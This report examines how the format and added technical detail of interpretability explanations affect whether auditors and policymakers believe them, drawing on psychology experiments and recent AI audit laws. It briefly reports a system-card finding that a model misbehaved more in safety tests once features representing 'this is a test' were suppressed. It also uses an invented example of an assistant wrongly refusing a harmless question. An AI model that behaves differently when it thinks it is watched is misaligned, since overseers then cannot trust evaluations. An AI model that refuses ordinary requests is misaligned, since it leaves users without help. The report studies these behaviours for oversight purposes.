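# How the presentation of interpretability explanations affects their credibility to auditors and policymakers

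## What are auditors and policymakers shown, and what does it mean to find it credible?

An interpretability explanation is an account of why an AI model behaves as it does, based on analysis of the model's inputs, outputs or internal workings. The companies that build large models need such explanations because they design the training process but not the abilities that result from it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) noted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the neural mechanisms behind what their models have learned to do.

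People outside the companies now receive these explanations too. Auditors have to judge whether a developer controls its model, and officials whether a rule on AI is working. Both may read the developer's own explanation, and most can't check it against the model. Whether they believe it may depend on its accuracy, but also on its length, whether it includes diagrams and numbers, and how scientific it sounds. They might not notice if an explanation only restated the model's behaviour in technical words.

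Almost no experiments have tested how working auditors or policymakers respond to findings about a model's internals. The available evidence comes from the psychology of explanation, user studies of AI systems, experiments with professionals, and the record of safety reviews in other industries. It applies only indirectly to an auditor reading about a language model.

### One refusal, explained in four formats

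Suppose that a company's chat assistant receives the question "How do I kill a process that has frozen on my server?" and refuses to answer. "Kill" is the ordinary computing term for stopping a program, so the refusal is a mistake, and an auditor asks why it happened. The company could reply in at least four formats. (The case and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

The oldest of these formats is the feature-attribution chart, which scores each word of the question by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest way to compute a score is to change one word and measure how the output changes. If the assistant refuses 90% of the time when the question contains "kill", and 15% of the time when researchers replace it with "stop", then "kill" scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. More elaborate methods such as SHAP average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, because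 its effect can depend on them. The auditor sees a tall bar over "kill" and short bars elsewhere. The chart covers only this one question and doesn't show how the model used the word.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in those numbers that researchers treat as standing for a concept. An auditor shown a labelled feature might see the label "violence toward people", a reading of 8.3 at the word "kill", and a few other passages on which the same feature was strongly active. The reading is a measurement, but the label is somebody's interpretation of the passages. Researchers once hoped that single neurons would serve as features, but, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Researchers therefore use mathematical methods to extract directions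 that look less mixed.

In a circuit diagram, boxes stand for components of the model and arrows for the influence of one on another. Here arrows might run from "kill" to "violence toward people", then to "harmful request", then to the refusal, with a thinner arrow from "computer administration" showing an influence against refusing that is too weak to prevent it. The diagram commits the company to much more than the chart does, because every arrow is a causal claim. Researchers can test an arrow by suppressing the component where it starts and watching the component where it ends. If they switch off "violence toward people" and the assistant still refuses, the diagram is wrong.

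The company might instead send two sentences of prose: "The assistant mistook a question about software for a request to harm someone. Our internal analysis traced the error to an overactive violence representation, which we have corrected." This version is the easiest to read, but readers would have the most trouble connecting it to a particular measurement, because it could be based on an experiment on the model's internals, an attribution chart, or a guess.

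Policymakers probably see the prose version of an explanation most often. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that a clinician needs to know which features of a case drove a diagnosis, while a policymaker relies on system-level summaries of fairness or compliance. They add that raw research output can mean little even to an engineer. For example, a finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" does not tell a developer what to repair.

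The formats belong to different research traditions. Sharkey and colleagues trace attribution methods to the question of why a model made one particular decision. Labelled features and circuits belong mostly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal components and computations that cause a model's behaviour across a whole class of problems. In one common approach researchers break the network into parts, then form hypotheses about what each part does, then test the hypotheses. Labels and diagrams are already available at the end of the middle step, before anyone has tested them, and they look the same then as they do afterwards. (Findings can have weaknesses even after testing, a matter for a later section.)

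### Faithful, plausible, credible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's own. They define the degree of explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs *D* as how closely the intermediate values *sᵢ* implied by the explanation match the model's activations *xᵢ* at every layer *i*.

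The difference matters in the frozen server example. One explanation of the refusal is that the model represents violence as a concept and misapplies it. Another is that the model reacts to a short list of words, including "kill", regardless of their meaning. If every refused question in the company's test set contains a word on the list, both explanations predict the same refusals and both pass as behaviourally faithful. But only the first explanation predicts that the model will refuse a threat that uses none of those words. An auditor who wants to know how the assistant will behave on untested questions therefore has good reason to ask which explanation correctly describes the model's internal workings.

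Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a reader, which depends on what the reader expects. Sharkey and colleagues cite several accurate findings that most people would not have guessed. Image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network built like a language model learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) by a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A reviewer who ranked explanations by plausibility would have given both of these a low rank.

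Perceived credibility is how far a reader believes an explanation, as measured by a rating or by what the reader does next. Warranted credibility is how far the reader should believe it, given the evidence on the page. It is close to faithfulness but not the same. A company might give an auditor a correct feature label without having tested it, and the auditor would be right to withhold belief. A carefully tested explanation can also deserve belief and turn out to be wrong.

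Presentation does harm when it changes perceived credibility without changing warranted credibility. For example, if the company adds eight more untested boxes to its circuit diagram, the diagram looks more thorough, but the auditor has no better reason to believe it. Adding the results of switching off each component would give the auditor a better reason.

Interpretability research may be unusually prone to this because its measurements are so exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight in a network, can intervene anywhere in it and can repeat experiments perfectly, yet still struggle to understand it. A reading of 8.3 can be exactly right even if the label beside it is wrong.

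### Measuring whether a reader can tell good from bad

A study that reports only how much people believed an explanation cannot distinguish a reader who has learned something from a reader who has become easier to please. The useful measure is discrimination:

discrimination = mean rating of good explanations − mean rating of bad explanations

In a constructed example, readers rate equal numbers of good and bad explanations from 1 to 7, first in a plain version and then with irrelevant technical detail added to all of them.

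| Version | Good explanations | Bad explanations | Average credibility | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| With irrelevant detail | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Average credibility rises from 4.0 to 4.8, but readers lose more than half of their ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. A developer might present the higher average as successful communication. A study that tested only good explanations would have found a gain of 0.2 and little cause for concern.

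The measure has limits. If detail raised every rating by one point, discrimination would stay at 2.0, but a reviewer who accepts anything rated 4 or higher would now accept the average bad explanation, which used to fail. So the ratings of bad explanations also need to be considered separately. The spread of ratings matters too, because a gap of 0.8 is large only if readers mostly agree with one another. Finally, somebody has to decide beforehand which explanations are good. In a psychology experiment, the researchers can write a sound explanation from a textbook and a circular one to compare it with. With an AI model, they would first have to know how the model works, which interpretability researchers are still trying to find out.

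Many user studies of AI show people a model's answers, with or without explanations, and record whether people follow those answers, rather than asking them to rate the explanations. This gives two further measures, agreement with the model and detection of its errors, and one can rise while the other falls. In another constructed case, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, a reader follows 68 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reader follows 78 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 78% to 95%, and the share of correct final decisions rises from 78% to 81%. But the reader now catches only 3 of the 20 errors, down from 10. Overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong, has risen from 50% to 85%.

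People's ratings of an explanation can differ from whether they follow the model. A doctor may find an explanation impressive but overrule the model because she knows the patient, while someone short of time may follow the model despite thinking its explanation is poor.

Error detection is the measure closest to an auditor's job. Auditors usually review a developer's claim, such as the claim to have corrected the violence representation. Most of these claims may well be sound, in which case an auditor who accepted all of them would usually be right but would be of no use, because they would miss every unsound claim. Studies of how often people agree with a model's answers therefore provide only indirect evidence about auditors, and studies of average ratings provide even weaker evidence unless they included bad explanations.

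### Who the reviewers are, and how explanations reach them

In this report, a reviewer is anyone who must judge an explanation that someone else supplies. The report is about auditors and policymakers, though company boards, courts and journalists are in much the same position.

The most public channel is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, includes interpretability evidence. Researchers at the company looked for internal features that seemed to represent the idea that a scenario was fake or a test, suppressed them, and reported that the model then misbehaved more often in some of the safety tests. This intervention is better evidence than a label alone, but readers of the card see only the labels, charts and written conclusion. They cannot repeat the experiment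 without the model's weights, which Anthropic does not release. More generally, Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods require direct access to weights and activations, but the frontier models that prompt the most concern are often proprietary, and people outside the research community often lack the expertise to use the methods anyway.

Explanations can also reach reviewers in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A later section covers how well reviewers find flaws in such arguments. In an external evaluation, outside specialists test the model itself, with whatever access the developer allows. Some reviewers will soon be in place because the law requires them.

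Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes beyond the earlier California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

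Under that Act, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with its duties, which include publishing a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The developer can publish those summaries in a system card. None of these duties requires interpretability evidence, so such evidence will be part of an audit where the developer chooses to rely on it. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, unredacted, but may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The access clause does not mention running experiments on the model. The auditing body must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but the lead auditor who signs the report need not be one of them.

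On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

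In the European Union the reviewer is a public authority, the European Commission, whose powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. In principle, the Commission can therefore test an explanation, unlike a reader who has only the system card.

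The United States has only a voluntary commitment at the federal level. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on whether its controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", and to have a board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. For now, each company and its auditor will decide together what counts as an adequate explanation.

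## Does irrelevant technical detail make an explanation more convincing?

When a company and its auditor agree between themselves on what counts as an adequate explanation, the company can make its own explanation look better by adding technical detail. Some details are evidence, such as the result of switching off a component. Others are true and sound scientific but have no bearing on whether the explanation is right. Since 2008, psychologists have measured how such irrelevant details affect readers.

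In most of the psychology experiments on this question, the irrelevant detail is neuroscience, and the thing to be explained is a quirk of human behaviour. The parallel with interpretability is fairly close, because brain activity relates to behaviour roughly as activations relate to a model's output, and most readers can't check claims about either. The parallel is weakest on relevance. The psychologists deliberately added neuroscience they knew was irrelevant, whereas an auditor may have no way to tell whether a sentence about a model's activations is padding or exactly the information they need.

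### Brain scans and the curse of knowledge

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. If half the population knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, for example, someone who knows it might guess that 80% do.

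For each finding, the researchers wrote a good and a bad explanation, plus a second version of each that added a claim about the brain. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. The added claim was that brain scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Every mental habit involves the brain somewhere, so naming the place doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

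One could easily write an equivalent explanation for the assistant that refused to help with a frozen server. "The assistant refused because it treated the question as one it should not answer" restates the refusal. "Activation analysis locates this decision in the model's refusal circuitry" adds a technical claim that may be true, but the auditor still doesn't know why an ordinary question activated that circuitry.

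The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. They scored each explanation from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Each novice and expert saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, so they could not compare the two versions. The students saw both because there were too few of them to split.

All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. When the researchers added neuroscience, novices and students rated the bad explanations higher, while experts did not. The experts instead marked down the good explanations that contained it. For novices and students, then, discrimination fell because bad explanations gained. The students' result is the more uncomfortable, since they were studying the very subject that misled them. (A later section asks whether auditors are more like the students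 or the experts.)

In *Critiquing a Classic*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic admired the paper but thought it supported only modest conclusions. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale, and all the average ratings lay between −1 and +1, so it is hard to say whether the effect was large. The three groups may have differed in education, interests and age as well as in their knowledge of the brain. Most seriously, the explanations with neuroscience were longer and contained both a psychological and a neural explanation, while the others contained only one, so readers might have been responding to length or complexity. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a "double psychology" condition, with extra psychological material in place of the neuroscience.

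### Length and neuroscience each add a little

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effect of neuroscience from the effect of length. For four of the original findings, they wrote a long and a short version of every explanation. They lengthened the plain explanations with superfluous wording about psychology, much as Neuroskeptic had proposed, and trimmed the neuroscience explanations to the plain ones' original length. The raters were 204 undergraduates and 177 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

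Long explanations received an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.12 for short ones. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. The two effects were independent, so a long explanation that included neuroscience benefited from both.

Both gains are small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 points, so each gain is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If an auditor's ratings of many explanations formed a bell curve with the pass mark at the average, a gain of that size would move about 5 more explanations in every 100 above the mark. An explanation's quality mattered about three times as much, with good explanations rated 0.58 and bad ones −0.13.

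In the 2015 study, adding neuroscience seems to have raised the ratings of good and bad explanations by similar amounts. Weisberg and colleagues tested for an interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality, and their best-fitting statistical model did not include one. In 2008, most of the gain had gone to bad explanations. An equal gain does not make good and bad explanations harder to tell apart, but it still raises some bad explanations above a fixed pass mark.

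The effect of length may be less reliable than it looks from the averages. Women rated long explanations well above short ones (0.38 for long, −0.03 for short), but men rated them about the same (0.27 for long, 0.33 for short), and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also mention an earlier experiment in which adding neuroscience raised ratings but adding social psychology did not. But *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites other experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that also gave the phenomenon an empty label.

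General education seems to offer little protection against irrelevant detail. Half of the Mechanical Turk workers reported an advanced degree and nearly all had attended college, yet they responded to neuroscience and length much as the undergraduates did, and gave higher ratings overall. This matters for officials and board members, who are usually well educated, but not in machine learning.

### When the reader can compare two explanations

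In a second experiment, Weisberg and colleagues showed 130 undergraduates and 130 Mechanical Turk workers a good and a bad explanation of the same finding, side by side. Participants chose the more satisfying one or called them equal, so someone answering at random would have picked the good explanation a third of the time.

| Which explanation contained neuroscience | How often people chose the good one |
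|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

Readers who could compare a good explanation with a bad one were fairly good at choosing the good one, as long as both looked equally scientific. When only the bad one mentioned the brain, they chose the good one about half the time, which is still better than chance. Most of the drop came from the undergraduates. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the researchers found no reliable difference between these pairs and the pairs without neuroscience.

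Participants also wrote down their reasons, and 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain counted it in the explanation's favour. But some people saw the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that the neuroscience "just states where the processing is occurring". The same objection applies to a lot of interpretability evidence, such as a report that a certain layer is active whenever the model refuses.

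An auditor seldom receives two rival explanations of one behaviour. When one does, perhaps because an outside evaluator disputes the developer's account, the developer may be the only party able to write about the model's internals. If the developer is wrong, the auditor faces something like the mixed pair. Nobody has tested auditors this way, and the internal evidence in a real dispute might well be relevant, so the experiment gives reason for caution but can't predict how auditors would judge.

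A third experiment tested whether the effect depends on technical vocabulary. Some explanations used terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", while others used plain words such as "brain scans". People rated the two versions about equally, and rated both higher than explanations that did not mention the brain. Plain language may therefore do little to remove the advantage. If the result carries over, the short prose reply about the frozen server could gain as much credibility from the words "our internal analysis" as from a labelled feature. Pictures don't seem necessary either. The 2008 texts had none, and *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) found little support for the idea that brain images are unduly persuasive.

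### Do readers prefer a more basic science?

If length and jargon don't fully account for the effect, it may come from something specific to neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed instead that neuroscience is one case of a wider preference for reductive explanations, which describe a thing in terms of smaller parts or more fundamental processes. They ordered six sciences from least to most fundamental: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. If people have this wider preference, adding irrelevant information from the next more fundamental science should make an explanation in any of these fields seem better.

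One of their 24 examples concerns male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females but also bob faster when they see another male. The good explanation is that the bobbing is an aggressive display to defend territory. The bad one is that the males are seeking mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season, which doesn't explain why they bob faster at the sight of another male. To each explanation, the researchers added a sentence from the next level down, saying that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher testosterone levels. They kept all versions of an explanation within four words of the same length and had experts confirm that the added sentences explained nothing further.

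The 147 Mechanical Turk workers and 112 undergraduates in the sample rated reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the others 1.04, on a scale from −3 to +3. When each science was analysed separately, only psychology showed a statistically significant effect. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed non-significant differences in the same direction, while in social science the reductive explanations received lower ratings (0.90 against 1.13). Participants also rated neuroscience as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than physics, chemistry or biology, so its standing, as well as reduction, could have contributed to the result for psychology.

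The proposal matters for interpretability because mechanistic explanations are reductive by design. They explain an output in terms of components and a component in terms of its weights. If readers do favour an explanation simply because it is lower-level, they will find mechanistic explanations more convincing than they should, whether or not anyone has tested them.

More recent evidence suggests that the preference may not be so general. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and in some cases identical materials, and could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. Readers might have grown used to scientific-sounding text, although the experiments did not test that.

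### What the replications found

The original neuroscience effect has held up better, though not in every respect. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, collected between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, and adding neuroscience made it less satisfying.

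The table below compares their ratings with those of the Mechanical Turk workers in the lizard experiment, who used the wider scale. The gap column shows how well each group discriminated between explanations.

| Raters | Version | Good explanations | Bad explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Väth and colleagues | Plain | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| | With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
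| Online workers, Hopkins and colleagues | Plain | 1.71 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| | With reductive detail | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Irrelevant detail narrowed the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations in both experiments. With the detail added, the online workers rated the bad explanations higher, while the Göttingen students rated the good explanation more than half a point lower and the bad one about the same. An auditor who responded like the online workers would accept bad explanations, and one who responded like the students would lose confidence in a sound explanation because the company had padded it. A company with a good explanation therefore has its own reason to leave out irrelevant detail.

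The classroom figures need some caution. They concern a single finding, and Väth and colleagues did not fit a statistical model to them. The results also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. In Hopkins and colleagues' undergraduate groups, reductive detail did not significantly favour the bad explanations.

The lecturer in Göttingen intended the exercise to make students more alert to empty explanations. After collecting the ratings, she displayed them, explained the experiment to the class and compared the results with those from 2008. But each student gave a rating only once, before the debriefing, so the data cannot show whether anyone became harder to mislead.

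Väth and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 430 people, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to those with a university post in neuroscience. This time they used all 18 findings, and each person rated up to four explanations, one of each type. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. As in the 2015 ratings, they found no significant sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

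Raters distinguished only slightly between good and bad explanations. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a gap of 0.69 on a scale from −3 to +3. The corresponding figures from 2008 were 0.88 and −0.28. Ratings differed about as much among the 18 findings being explained as they did between real explanations and restatements. A reviewer's rating could therefore depend as much on which behaviour a company chose to explain as on whether the company had explained it.

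Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. They describe the effects as typically small or moderate, and found no objective change in people's understanding of the material. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they judged how convincing a text was or gave a verdict as mock jurors.

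That difference is partly reassuring for auditors, whose job is closer to reaching a verdict than to rating satisfaction. It also limits what can be inferred from the 2008, 2015 and 2024 experiments, in which participants judged satisfaction or quality. According to The Psychologist, researchers who found a similar effect in articles about education said that perhaps the most important next step was to test teachers, administrators and policymakers. The magazine added that their articles with neuroscience were also longer and had more pictures. Neuroskeptic had found the same kind of confound in the 2008 study.

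### Accurate but useless information about an unfair model

An experiment from July 2026 comes much closer to what an auditor does. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested "trust junk", material that raises trust in a model without helping the reader assess it. They took the term from earlier work on data visualisation. Everything they showed people was accurate.

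They built a deliberately unfair model from the records of about 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, in the 1990s. The model predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, whatever their grades or class rank.

The model is less accurate than a rule that predicts a pass for everybody, because it is right 93.7% of the time and 94.8% of candidates passed. The two rules differ only for Black men, whom the model predicts will fail. The gap of 1.1 percentage points therefore means that Black men who passed outnumber those who failed by about 11 for every 1,000 candidates in the data, so the model's predictions of failure are wrong more often than right. The 93.7% figure sounds impressive on its own, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot work this out, because the calculation also needs the overall pass rate.

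The researchers recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to three conditions. In the Baseline condition, 28 people saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the model's source (computer scientists at a prestigious university). In the Model condition, 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. In the Everything condition, 28 people saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with those of others, and short profiles of similar candidates. Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass.

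People in the Everything condition agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the Baseline and Model conditions. They also relied on the model more when they should not have, and wrongly following it made up 89.3% of their errors, against 75.3% in the other conditions. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in Baseline. The Model condition's score of 20.1 did not differ reliably from either. People in the Everything condition were also more satisfied with the explanation, scoring 34.2 against 26.4 in the other conditions.

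No one fully identified what drove the predictions, and only three participants, one in each condition, partly did. In Baseline, 12 of the 28 participants (43%) mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers, and Correll and colleagues report that people in the other two conditions did so less often. Baseline participants also complained more often that important information was missing, although the larger displays lacked it too.

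This is the most direct evidence so far that extra information can make people accept a bad model, but it comes from one small experiment, and its 83 participants were members of the public, not auditors. The researchers added several kinds of material together, so it is unclear whether the charts, the similar candidates or the amount of material persuaded people. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust. Participants also answered four fairness questions, about race, gender, overall bias and overall ethics. Only the race question produced a significant difference, with an average of 3.9 out of 7 in Baseline and 4.8 in both of the fuller conditions.

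Two features of the design complicate the result further. All participants judged the same unfair model, so the experiment can show that they trusted it too much, but not that they became worse at telling models apart. Some of the material also obscured the model's unfairness. The profiles of similar candidates gave their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man. The researchers also left out statistics that would have exposed the model's dependence on race and gender. Part of the effect may therefore come from selective disclosure.

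The study's selective disclosure is realistic for readers of system cards, because developers choose what goes into them. An auditor with legal powers is better placed than the participants, who could not ask for a table of the model's predictions by race and sex that would have settled the matter.

### More detail can also lower trust or hide errors

Earlier user studies show that extra information does not always persuade people. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 people on an online course who marked one another's essays. A statistical procedure then corrected the marks for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only the final grade and a sentence saying that it came from their peers. A second group also read an explanation of the procedure that mentioned its "expectation maximization algorithm". The third group read the same explanation and saw the original marks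 beside the final grade.

The amount of information made little difference to learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Among those who did worse than expected, average trust (from 0 to 6) was 3.02 with the bare grade, 3.72 with the explanation and 2.77 with the explanation plus the original marks. Across all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect. The groups had only 30 to 39 people each and were further divided by whether the learners were disappointed, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the pattern fits the idea that people examine an explanation closely when the result has surprised them, and that seeing numbers can then remind them of their grievance or confuse them.

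Participants in the bar-exam experiment had nothing at stake and no particular reason to be suspicious. An auditor who has already seen the model misbehave may be more like a disappointed learner, and a long technical explanation might make that auditor more doubtful. Auditors have less reason to scrutinize an explanation during a routine annual audit in which nothing has obviously gone wrong.

Trust can also stay level while error detection gets worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model multiplied characteristics of the apartment, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, by fixed numbers and added up the results. Some participants saw these fixed numbers, and others saw only the predicted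 price. The model used two characteristics for some people and eight for others. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

Here the extra information was an accurate and complete account of the model's workings, which no developer can offer for a large language model. People who saw the workings of the two-characteristic model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were not significantly more inclined to follow its predictions when doing so would have helped them.

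In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected these errors less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got much the same result.

The researchers suspected that readers busy with the model's arithmetic had overlooked how unusual the apartments were. Two further experiments support this. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw its workings corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the workings nearly disappeared. In an unplanned later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw the workings of the eight-characteristic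 model did worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices.

Detail can therefore mislead reviewers even when it doesn't impress them. Even relevant, faithful information takes attention, and a reviewer who spends an afternoon tracing a circuit diagram has less attention left to check whether the company tested the right cases. The apartment studies predate current language models and used members of the public, but the limited-attention explanation does not depend on the type of model. It is at least as likely to apply to a diagram with dozens of components as to a list of eight numbers.

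### Longer answers from language models

Language models can produce a page of fluent explanation as easily as a sentence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people mistake length for knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, to answer questions and explain the answers. Participants then estimated the probability that each answer was correct from the explanation alone.

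The study involved 301 people in the United States. The researchers drew many of the multiple-choice questions from specialist subjects, so that most participants would have to rely on the explanation rather than their own knowledge. They also selected questions on which the models' confidence varied. On the final question sets, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%, so an attentive reader had many wrong answers to doubt.

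People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second round, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths, each with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. That gap narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so the wording caused at least part of it.

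The effect is in the same direction as in the 2015 length experiment, and the bar-exam study has since found a similar rise in trust with a larger display. Participants estimated whether a claim was correct, which is fairly close to an audit decision. The explanations were less like the material an auditor sees. Each was a language model's argument for an answer on a subject such as history or medicine, not an account of the computation that produced the answer. Participants also judged single answers and could not ask questions, whereas an auditor reads a whole body of evidence and can ask for more. Like many readers of interpretability findings, the participants could not check the answer for themselves.

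## Do readers notice when an explanation is circular or empty?

People who read language models' answers on specialist subjects had no way to check them, but an empty explanation should be easier to catch because the fault is visible on the page. An auditor doesn't need access to a model's weights to see that a company has only repeated what the model did. Experiments suggest that people usually notice this kind of repetition in plain words but are much more forgiving of it in technical language. The participants were students and members of the public, and the explanations were mostly about chemistry, biology or simple apps, so the results apply to auditors only by analogy.

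### Four faults a reader could see

The assistant that refused to help with a frozen server can illustrate each fault, again with invented explanations. A circular explanation restates what it should explain: "The assistant refused because it declined to answer the question." A tautological explanation is also circular, but a word's definition hides the repetition. An auditor could mistake "The assistant refused because the question contained a refusal trigger" for a discovery if they didn't know that a refusal trigger is anything that makes the assistant refuse.

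A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. For example, "The assistant refused because of the way it processed the question" doesn't explain the refusal, because the same could be said of every answer the assistant gives.

A logically invalid explanation does give information, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A company might write, "Our violence feature is active whenever the assistant reads a threat. It was active here, so the assistant took the question for a threat." But something else might also activate the feature, such as the word "kill" on its own. A circular explanation is logically valid, because every statement follows from itself, so an auditor who checks only whether the conclusion follows will accept it.

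### Technical terms make circular explanations more satisfying

In the brain-scan experiments, irrelevant neuroscience made restatements more satisfying to most readers. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) tested when and why technical language has this effect. The study used three phenomena that few people can explain: the crystals known as wine diamonds, the light that some candy gives off when crushed, and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer.

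Their first three experiments each had about 735 participants, recruited online. The first used circular explanations. For why candy gives off light when crushed, the explanation was that because the candy is crushed, "this can result in visible light". The second used partial explanations, which gave some of the mechanism. The third used complete explanations, which for candy was that crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, leading to discharges of energy that produce the light.

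Each explanation came in three versions. The first was plain, the second added jargon such as "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" to the plain text, and the third replaced some of the plain words with jargon without changing the length. Each participant read one version of each kind, each about a different phenomenon, and rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
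|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Partial | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
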